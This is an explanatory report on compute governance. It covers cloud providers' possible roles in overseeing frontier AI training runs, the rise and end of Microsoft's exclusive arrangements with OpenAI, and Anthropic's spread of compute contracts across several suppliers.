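# Exclusive Cloud Partnerships and the Oversight of Frontier AI Training Runs

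## Cloud providers and the oversight of large training runs

Cloud providers rent out computing power in their data centres. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, train their models mostly on rented machines. Since about 2023, some researchers and officials have proposed that cloud providers help governments oversee the largest training runs. Under these proposals, a provider would verify its customers' identities, track how much computing power they use, and cut off any that broke the rules. How well this could work depends a good deal on how developers buy their computing power.

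### What a training run consumes

An AI language model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. In pretraining, the model processes huge amounts of text, and the weights shift a little at each step so that it predicts the next word better. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant, among other things. A frontier training run is one that produces one of the most capable models of its time. Inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests, uses the same kinds of chips and, across the industry, more of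 them.

Large training runs use accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The computing power a run uses, or "compute", is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading accelerator of the time, running for 90 days. A server holding eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the servers would need some 75 megawatts, not counting cooling. The largest run on public record is that of xAI's Grok 4, which the research organisation Epoch AI puts at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The biggest runs now draw over 100 megawatts, about twenty times what GPT-3 needed in 2020, according to Poleg in *Frontier training power draw*.

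Large training runs take months. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, and since 2020 the training time of frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects training times to stop growing at around nine months, because chips and methods improve so fast that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later.

Most training runs are smaller than these records. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Data centres have also grown beyond what a single run needs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta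 could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's rented capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts, so a run drawing 100 megawatts would use about a twentieth of it. A provider therefore cannot infer that a large training run is under way just because a customer rents many chips.

### What renting involves

Developers rent computing power because building data centres is expensive. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest AI data centre Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, cost about $35 billion and holds the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. The provider pays for the building, chips, power and network, and spreads the cost over years and across many customers.

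The customer orders servers, either on demand or reserved for days or months, and uses them remotely. The provider's management software assigns the machines, monitors them for faults and records usage for billing. For small customers, the provider usually divides each physical server into several virtual ones, which different customers can use. A developer training a large model gets machines to itself and may rent them as "bare metal", meaning it runs all the software and the provider controls only the network and the hardware.

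The provider knows how many chips of which type the customer has, for how long, and how they are connected. It can usually measure power draw and the traffic between servers. It does not normally see the customer's code or data, which its terms of service bar it from inspecting except for maintenance or when legally compelled. The information it does have can still help show what a cluster is being used for. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that a cluster answering users' requests constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a cluster used for training mostly reads data stored on site.

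### The case for compute governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which has nineteen authors, including several OpenAI staff. They argue that compute matters because models improve predictably as developers use more of it in training, and the amount used to train notable systems doubled about every six months from 2010, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years. They also argue that compute is easier to govern than the other things an AI developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

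The compute for a large training run is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that may cover several football fields. Epoch AI tracks the construction of such sites through satellite images and permits, and found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. They also concede that satellites cannot show what the chips are computing, and that only the data centre's owner can report it.

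Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, however, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, but nobody can measure a research team's talent this way. Few firms supply compute. When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. At the time, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPU design, and a few large companies dominated cloud computing. Frontier developers have since become less dependent on Nvidia, as Anthropic rents large numbers of Amazon's and Google's own chips, but Amazon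 and Google are among the same few cloud companies.

Most regulation concerns how people use a product, but Sastry and colleagues argue that the use of an AI model is much harder to monitor than its training. A single copy of a finished model runs on relatively few chips, and its weights can leak or be stolen, after which no one can find all the copies. Training happens once, in a place that someone can locate.

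Lawmakers have mostly turned this reasoning into compute thresholds, which are numbers of FLOP above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one at 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold works only if someone can establish how much compute a run used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither Executive Order 14110 nor the European Union's AI Act came with an independent technical means of checking the developer's figure, and that the order tacitly relied on cloud providers to identify and report the relevant training.

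The Claude figures complicate compute-based oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) had recommended compute-based rules, arguing that the burden would be light because only a few companies could attempt frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. If some frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold set there misses them. McCandlish drew that conclusion himself, and the company now recommends 10²⁵, as IT之家 reports. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) went further in *backslashN's Shortform*, fearing that chips outside any monitoring scheme might soon be enough for dangerous models. Another commenter replied that a claim about "most" Claude models leaves open the possibility that the strongest used more.

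Heim, Anderljung and Belfield acknowledged that better algorithms lower the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability, but argued that as long as more compute still produces a better model, the best models will come from the few developers with the most of it. Their argument doesn't cover a developer who, two years later, reaches a level that was dangerous when the leaders reached it. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 6,000 H100s for 90 days. A provider can still spot an order of that size in its billing system, but many more customers could place one. The argument for compute governance therefore still holds, but it means watching more customers.

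### Four roles for the provider

Satellites can locate a data center, but only its operator knows who is using the chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues want cloud providers to fill this gap. They draw on the rules for banks, which governments have long required to verify customers, keep records and block suspect payments. There are far fewer companies that can host a frontier training run than there are banks. Heim, Fist and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers.

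As a *securer*, the provider protects what the customer keeps on its machines. Its guards, access controls and firewalls are there to stop thieves from copying a model's weights out of the data centre. Heim and colleagues judge current measures good enough against opportunists, if the customer also does its part, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

As a *record keeper*, a cloud provider retains the usage data it already collects for billing. If a model caused serious harm and nobody admitted to making it, records of who rented how many chips, and when, would help investigators trace the developer. Providers would have to do little beyond keeping the data, and Heim and colleagues call this role highly feasible.

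As a *verifier*, a cloud provider would compare a developer's declarations with the pattern of use on its machines and flag any mismatch. For example, a developer might declare that it is training several small models, none of which reaches a reporting threshold, when it is training one large one. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably recognise large pretraining runs and estimate their size from data they already have. Providers cannot currently check finer details, such as which data went into the model, without seeing the customer's code or data.

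A cloud provider acting as an *enforcer* withholds compute. It could, for instance, refuse to supply chips for a run above the threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Suspending an account is technically easy, and providers do it routinely. The difficulty is legal, because in 2024 no American authority obliged a provider to halt a domestic customer's training run.

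*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews several objections to giving private companies this much responsibility, including that privacy is a serious hurdle for compute governance even where the technology works. Another is that capable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. Both objections are strongest for inference, where a provider would have to sift enormous numbers of small requests from the public. Oversight of training intrudes less on privacy because it concerns a small number of corporate customers with very long jobs, and someone still had to train the open-weight model on a large cluster before releasing it.

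### One provider, several, or none

Heim and colleagues had in mind an independent cloud provider acting as an intermediary between the developer and the regulator, but they acknowledged that the leading developers did not buy compute that way. In practice, these developers get compute through three kinds of arrangement.

A developer's contract may include a training exclusivity term, which requires the developer to get its computing power from one cloud provider, as OpenAI's early deal with Microsoft did.

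An AI developer may instead buy computing power from several providers at once, which the industry calls multi-cloud. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, added the specialist provider CoreWeave in April 2026, and then agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from its competitor xAI.

A developer may own its data centres, as Google and Meta mostly do. To include these companies, Heim and colleagues say "compute providers" where others say "cloud providers", since a developer could otherwise escape the rules by calling its usage internal.

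The categories fit individual training runs better than they fit companies. Meta began renting computing capacity from outside suppliers in late 2025, in addition to the capacity it owns. Google trains its own models and rents chips to Anthropic, and xAI now develops models and rents computing capacity to one of its rivals.

Relying on a single provider could make oversight easier, because one firm sees everything, or harder, because that firm depends on the customer. Heim and colleagues supply arguments for both views. A run that stays with one provider is relatively straightforward to spot, even if it spans several data centres, because one company holds all the records. If the run is split among several providers, none of them has all the records unless they pool commercially sensitive data about their customers, which may raise antitrust problems. Heim and colleagues doubted that anyone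 would split a run to stay below a threshold, because if the threshold were set just above existing models, a next-generation run would have to be spread over more than ten providers. This argument is weaker if a frontier model needs less compute than they assumed.

Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when developer and provider are close partners, because both profit from the developer's rapid progress. The sums involved have grown since they wrote. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and a provider receiving even a fraction of that has an obvious reason not to question its customer closely. A developer with its own data centres is the extreme case, with a complete view of its own run and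 no outside supplier to report it. Adding suppliers makes each one less dependent on the developer but leaves each with a smaller part of the record. The better arrangement therefore depends on whether it is easier for a regulator to join up partial records or to make a dependent provider report honestly.

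## How Microsoft's exclusive deal with OpenAI worked and how it ended

For five and a half years OpenAI was the clearest example of a developer with a single cloud provider. Microsoft invested in the company, built the machines on which it trained its models and sold those models, under a contract that the two rewrote several times. Microsoft's exclusive right to sell the models ended in April 2026, but it had allowed other suppliers to provide computing for training fifteen months earlier. Press reports, such as Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), gave the April date for the end of the whole arrangement.

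### From $1 billion to $13 billion

OpenAI started in late 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and Microsoft sold it cloud services at a discount. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that his company had treated the discounted sales as a loss leader and hoped for some marketing benefit, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra (2026). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified the same day that after the laboratory's software beat an elite video-game player in August 2017, the founders concluded that further progress would "need a big computer" and began to discuss for-profit structures that could pay for one. Musk left the board in early 2018, and the others set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

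That July Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider", and Microsoft (2019) added that OpenAI would move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where the partners would build a platform to train and run its models. These terms made Azure the exclusive cloud for training, but the commercial terms were looser. OpenAI named Microsoft its "preferred partner" for selling its technology, but not its only one, and proposed to license only some of what it made before reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft would have no rights to any AGI that OpenAI built. OpenAI described AGI as a system that could match the world's experts in a field and master more fields than any one person.

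OpenAI's move to Azure took longer than the announcement implied. In May 2020 Microsoft unveiled a supercomputer that it had built for OpenAI alone and ranked among the world's five most powerful publicly disclosed machines. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its largest model at the time, on Azure. But staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, found an edit to OpenAI's public code from December 2020 labelled "move to azure". They took it as a sign that the migration was still under way 17 months after the deal. They describe the edit in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study of the deals that Microsoft, Amazon and Google struck with OpenAI and Anthropic. The date when Microsoft first hosted all of OpenAI's training is therefore uncertain by a year or more.

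In September 2020 Microsoft gained another exclusive right, a licence to GPT-3 itself. Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model, while OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusively" and assured customers that its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to its models, would continue as before. These accounts can both be true. The licence let Microsoft build the technology into its own products and develop it further, and OpenAI could not grant the same permission to Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI kept the right to sell its own products, as Nadella confirmed in his testimony.

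Microsoft invested again in 2021. In 2023 it put in $10 billion, its largest investment, which brought the total to $13 billion. That January, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it trained all of its models on Azure supercomputers and that Azure would remain its exclusive provider "across our research, API and products". Microsoft (2023) used almost the same words. Research includes training runs, whereas the API and products give customers access to finished models. So the companies were also confirming distribution exclusivity, which means that only one provider may sell a developer's models to cloud customers. A business that wanted OpenAI's models could get them from OpenAI or through Azure, but not from Amazon or Google.

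Being OpenAI's only supplier strained Microsoft's computing capacity. GeekWire reported from the same trial that Nadella called the investment a "one-way door". He explained that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it diverted scarce machines from its own AI teams. In July 2024 Microsoft told investors that it was short of AI capacity. FTC staff quote that statement and cite an October 2024 article in The Information in which OpenAI's leaders complained that Microsoft was too slow in supplying servers. By late 2024 Microsoft apparently could not add capacity as fast as OpenAI's demand grew.

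### Other suppliers come in

On January 21, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would replace its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could now look elsewhere for additional machines, but Microsoft had the first chance to supply them. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plan to build its own capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". The changes accompanied the launch of Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building very large data centres with partners.

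The rest of the contract stayed in place until 2030. OpenAI's API remained exclusive to Azure, and Microsoft kept its rights to the technology. Microsoft therefore gave up exclusivity over training well before exclusivity over sales. A regulator who wanted one company to be able to observe all of OpenAI's training runs would have preferred the reverse. The reason was probably commercial, since exclusive sales brought customers to Azure, while exclusive training tied up machines that Microsoft needed for other things. Nothing suggests that either company considered whether a single record of OpenAI's runs would be useful to anyone else, and they had no particular reason to.

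With a right of first refusal, Microsoft could still expect to hear of each large new order before another company filled it, so it would know roughly how much capacity OpenAI was adding. It would not be able to see what OpenAI then ran on another company's machines.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was examining the partnership when the terms changed, and published its findings in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The law firm Macfarlanes summarises the authority's conclusions on compute. Microsoft had for some years been the exclusive provider of most of the compute OpenAI needed. The companies' internal documents, among other evidence, indicated that this gave Microsoft a means "to exert significant pressure on OpenAI". The January change weakened this leverage because OpenAI could now turn to other providers.

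### The October 2025 restructuring

The right of first refusal lasted nine months. Microsoft announced new terms on October 28, 2025 in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent after the change, worth about $135 billion. It would have held 32.5 percent without OpenAI's recent fundraising rounds, which diluted every earlier owner's stake.

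OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI could then place a training run with any supplier without offering the work to Microsoft first.

Microsoft kept most of its position in sales. Any API product that OpenAI developed with another company had to stay on Azure. Non-API products could run on any cloud, and OpenAI could offer its API to US national security customers wherever they kept their data. OpenAI also gained the right to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria.

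Under the older contract, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue were to last until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. The new terms added an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration. They also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including models that OpenAI makes after AGI. Microsoft's rights to research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, were to end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The panel would have given outsiders a formal reason to examine OpenAI's systems, but only after OpenAI made a declaration. It would have judged what a finished system could do, which does not require monitoring a training run.

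One clause resembles the compute thresholds in AI legislation. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI by itself or with others, but if it used OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds". Microsoft described these as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day. The clause allowed OpenAI, the developer, to limit Microsoft, its cloud provider. Microsoft did not publish the thresholds or the method of checking them. To enforce the clause, OpenAI would have to find out how much compute Microsoft had used in its own data centres. A regulator faces the same difficulty with any company that trains on machines it owns.

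### The amendment of April 2026

A deal with Amazon soon tested the rules on which OpenAI products had to stay on Azure and which could leave. In February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon announced that Amazon would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft suggested it might dispute the deal but took no legal action.

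Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on April 27, 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI may now serve all its products to customers on any cloud, and that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and new products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own through 2030, whatever its technical progress, up to a cap that The Information put at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. Microsoft kept its 27 percent stake in OpenAI, as reported in The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

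Microsoft's announcement does not mention where OpenAI trains its models, because Microsoft no longer had an exclusive right over training to give up. It also does not mention the expert panel, whose remaining role is unclear now that the payments are no longer tied to AGI.

Microsoft's competitors then began to sell OpenAI's models, starting with Amazon, which offered them through Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models. On October 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that Google Cloud would offer its most advanced models and its Codex coding tools in Model Garden, Google's catalogue of models. According to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, the agreement brought OpenAI to customers of all three major US clouds and lets Google's customers pay with money they have already committed to Google. Both arrangements cover the sale of finished models,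 and the Google agreement does not put Google in a position to observe OpenAI's training.

### Which exclusive right put training runs in view

The three exclusive rights began and ended at different times.

| Exclusive right | What it prevented | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI renting computing power from anyone but Microsoft | July 2019 | January 2025; a right of first refusal on new capacity followed until October 2025 |
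| Licence | OpenAI licensing its technology to another company | September 2020, for GPT-3 | April 2026 |
| Distribution | Other cloud companies selling OpenAI's models | January 2023 at the latest | April 2026; partly relaxed in October 2025 |

The start date for exclusive distribution is the least certain. OpenAI's API ran on Azure from its launch in June 2020, and the 2019 promise to make Microsoft the exclusive cloud provider may already have covered it, but the 2023 statements are the earliest to mention the API explicitly.

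Only training exclusivity put a single outside company in a position to observe OpenAI's training runs. A provider that sells a finished model can learn who is sending it requests, which may help catch misuse, but by then the training is over and another company may have hosted it. Microsoft could have been the sole seller of every OpenAI model even if OpenAI had trained all of them on Oracle's cloud.

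The licence is closer to an exception, because under the October 2025 terms it covered OpenAI's research as well as its products, including models that OpenAI intends only for internal use. Microsoft might therefore learn of an unreleased model wherever OpenAI had trained it, even without exclusivity. But a licensee receives the model or the method, not the records of chips and hours that could be used to count FLOP, and it depends on the developer to hand over what the contract promises. A provider that hosts the run can collect those records without relying on the developer.

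### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft built and hosted OpenAI's supercomputers, so it knew how many accelerators they contained and how they were connected. It also needed usage records to bill OpenAI. It had reserved the 2020 machine for OpenAI, so it knew that any large job there was OpenAI's. Heim and colleagues considered such data enough to recognise a large pretraining run and estimate its size.

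The contract also gave Microsoft more access to OpenAI than a cloud provider would normally get. Nadella testified that Microsoft had obtained OpenAI's "know-how", the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and later the right to place one for every ten OpenAI employees. Microsoft could take part in "major decisions" that affected its ability to sell the technology. It also had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and the companies ran a joint safety board. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Nadella claimed that Microsoft could continue the work without OpenAI. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he told an interviewer, in remarks that the FTC staff quote.

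The FTC report gives the fullest account of what cloud companies learned from such partnerships. In January 2024 the agency ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, to hand over their agreements and related documents. It collected answers until that September, while Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive provider. Its staff found that the partnerships would give cloud companies direct access to the specifications of cutting-edge models and the methods for developing and testing them. One company called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for sharing knowledge of the technology. Another document described a partnership as a crystal ball that showed, years ahead, what infrastructure AI would need. At least one contract entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions.

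Most of these findings are anonymous because the FTC had to protect trade secrets. A reader usually cannot tell whether a passage concerns Microsoft and OpenAI, or Anthropic and one of its two backers. Given Nadella's testimony, the passage on embedded employees probably refers at least partly to Microsoft. The crystal ball passage could be about any of the three cloud companies.

Microsoft could know about OpenAI's models and plans without measuring its training runs. The public evidence, including Nadella's reported testimony and the FTC staff's findings, does not establish whether Microsoft ever added up the FLOP used to train a particular OpenAI model, or kept usage records that would let someone else do so. It is also unclear whether the engineers who ran the supercomputers shared what they saw with the Microsoft employees who dealt with OpenAI's research. Microsoft may not have hosted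 all of OpenAI's computing, either. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Azure was its exclusive provider for all workloads, but the CMA, which had access to internal documents, referred to only a majority of its compute. The CMA may simply have been more cautious in its wording. If not, some of OpenAI's computing took place where Microsoft could not observe it, even in the exclusive years.

The US government could have tested whether a cloud provider can verify a developer's claims while Executive Order 14110 was in force, a fifteen-month period that ended the same week in January 2025 that Microsoft relaxed its exclusivity. During that time, officials could have asked OpenAI how much compute a run had used and asked Microsoft, OpenAI's only cloud provider, whether the figure was plausible. The companies' announcements and the FTC's report do not show whether any official did this. The FTC study does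 show that an American agency can use its existing powers to obtain a provider's confidential documents about a developer. But the FTC was studying competition between companies, and it asked for agreements and strategy papers rather than logs of machine use.

### OpenAI's suppliers now

OpenAI has since signed contracts with at least six other companies. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an article from a newsletter that follows AI stocks, values OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion as of mid-November 2026. The figure is uncertain because it counts contracts at face value, including those for "up to" a certain sum, and relies on suppliers' filings and company announcements, as OpenAI has made no public filing.

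Oracle has the largest share of OpenAI's signed commitments, about $300 billion, all of it from Stargate. Microsoft has the $250 billion that OpenAI promised in October 2025. Amazon has a $38 billion contract and a later one that added $100 billion. CoreWeave and Cerebras, a chip maker that also rents out its own machines, account for the remaining $42.4 billion. Microsoft, which in 2019 was to be OpenAI's only cloud provider, now holds about a third of the total.

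Public descriptions of these deals are less precise about uses than about sums. In January 2025 Microsoft said a large new Azure order would support "all OpenAI products as well as training". The capacity that Microsoft allowed OpenAI to build was mainly for research and training, which suggests that Stargate sites host some of the largest runs. According to Directions on Microsoft, OpenAI wants Amazon's Trainium chips for "certain workloads", and its summer 2025 contract with Google is for running its services (inference). Under the separate October 2026 agreement, Google sells OpenAI's models rather than supplying its machines. TensorWave, a smaller provider that rents out AMD accelerators, also supplies OpenAI.

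The size of a supplier's contract does not reliably show whether it hosts training. Amazon's contracts make up less than a fifth of the signed total, but their 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity would be enough for twenty simultaneous runs of 100 megawatts each, about what the largest runs draw. A regulator looking for OpenAI's next frontier run would have to ask every large supplier, or ask OpenAI. When Microsoft was the exclusive provider, asking Microsoft would have been enough to find nearly all of OpenAI's frontier runs.

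Outsiders also struggle to judge how easily OpenAI could move its work between these companies. AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for $688 billion of the contracts, and only the CoreWeave and Cerebras contracts are known to be partly cancellable. Anthropic had to disclose much more about its own suppliers when it offered shares to the public.

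## Anthropic and buying from several suppliers

US law requires a company offering shares to the public to publish a prospectus describing its contracts and risks. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026, and amended it several times before trading began on November 19. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by the first amendment, on November 2, Anthropic had signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. No single supplier accounts for as much as a fifth of that total.

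### How the list of suppliers grew

Anthropic announced a partnership with Google Cloud in February 2023. That September it named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its primary cloud provider, in a deal under which Amazon would invest up to $4 billion. Anthropic also named AWS its primary training partner in November 2024, when Amazon promised another $4 billion. Anthropic kept using Google's TPU chips throughout, and in October 2025 it ordered many more. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the order was for up to a million TPUs, drawing over a gigawatt.

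Microsoft became a supplier on November 18, 2025, when Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In April 2026 Anthropic enlarged its deals with Google and Amazon. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts them at five gigawatts from Google and its chip partner Broadcom and up to five from Amazon. SpaceX, which now owns xAI and its Colossus data centres, became a supplier in May. In August the British company Nscale agreed to supply capacity from a campus in West Virginia for $45 billion over six years, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*. Lambda, a smaller American provider, also has a large contract. Anthropic's total capacity was due to grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and over 15 in 2028, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), which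 helps explain why it needed more than one supplier.

Anthropic buys from several suppliers, but in April 2026 it still called AWS "our primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". That phrase doesn't commit Anthropic to any share of spending or prevent it from using other suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend a larger minimum with Google than with Amazon, over a shorter period, although it may well spend more than the minimum with either. The data centers support the label better. Amazon built the New Carlisle site for Anthropic, and *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) described clusters of Amazon's Trainium chips for Anthropic that would draw several gigawatts. So "primary" is decent evidence that Anthropic trains a lot on Amazon's machines, but weak evidence about where it trained any particular model.

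### What the contracts require

The first version of the prospectus listed a minimum payment to Google of $114.5 billion, and the November 2 amendment raised it to $121.3 billion. Rijo reports the new figure, as does *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The terms for the main cloud suppliers are as follows.

| Supplier | Commitment | What can end it early |
|---|---|---|
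| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | A serious breach by Google that it fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | A serious breach by Amazon that it fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | A breach by Microsoft; Anthropic may also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, after initial periods that end in early 2027 |
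| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion, over six years | Failure by Nscale to find financing |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Failure by Lambda to secure a lease on its building |

Anthropic owes the first three minimums "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus, as quoted in Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. The deals with smaller suppliers are less certain. Lambda missed its lease deadline, so Anthropic may now leave that contract, and Nscale had not found its financing when the shares began trading, according to the analyst Patience.

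Unlike OpenAI's early deal with Microsoft, which fixed where OpenAI trained, these contracts fix how much Anthropic pays. Anthropic could run its largest job on Google's TPUs and leave some of Amazon's machines idle without breaking its commitments to Amazon, as long as it paid the minimum. An overseer therefore could not tell from the published terms which company would host the next frontier run.

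But the minimums might make a supplier more willing to report its customer. A provider that fears losing an account has a reason to stay quiet, but Anthropic cannot leave Google or Amazon just because one of them answered a regulator's questions, unless the contract treats the answer as a breach. That would depend on the confidentiality terms, which are hard to check from outside. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Anthropic had redacted large parts of the commercial agreements it filed, including prices and units of capacity.

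The list of suppliers is also provisional. About $213.8 billion of the total either depends on unmet conditions, such as financing or permits, or is in contracts that someone can already terminate, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. A regulator that listed the hosts today would have to revise the list within a year or so.

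Leased chips are the largest departure from ordinary cloud renting. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partner companies find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. Broadcom alone accounts for $161.2 billion of equipment leases, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic itself owns little of this infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started.

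### Three families of accelerator

Anthropic's suppliers offer GPUs, mostly Nvidia's but also AMD's, along with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. All of these chips mainly multiply very large tables of numbers, but they organise the work differently. An Nvidia GPU spreads it over thousands of small cores, which engineers program with Nvidia's CUDA software. A TPU uses a large fixed grid of multipliers, and a compiler called XLA schedules the movement of data through it in advance. Trainium also uses grids, with Amazon's own compiler.

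A model's weights are just numbers, so any of these chips can hold them, but the code that computes with them has to change. For each chip family, engineers rewrite the routines that run most often. They also decide again how to divide the model among chips, because the chips differ in memory and in the speed of the links between them. Then they have to check that the answers still match, since chips and compilers round numbers in slightly different ways. In September 2025 Anthropic traced some of Claude's faulty answers that summer to several bugs, one of them in the TPU compiler.

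Anthropic has paid this cost for every chip family it uses. In the prospectus, it describes an "orchestration layer", software that assigns jobs to Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Forlini reports that this software took years of investment to build. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying that it manages its compute "as a single, fungible pool".

Anthropic's pool of chips is "fungible" as a whole, but the chips in a single pretraining run probably are not. Thousands of chips each work on a share of the data and must combine their results before the next step begins, so the slowest chip or link holds up all the others. Engineers therefore want identical chips and very fast connections, which usually means one site or a few sites under one company's control. To pretrain one model on Trainium and TPUs together, Anthropic would have to balance machines of different speeds, reconcile differences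 in how they round numbers, and send updates between two companies' networks. This is possible, but Anthropic has little reason to do it when it can give the whole run to one chip family and use the other chips for other work.

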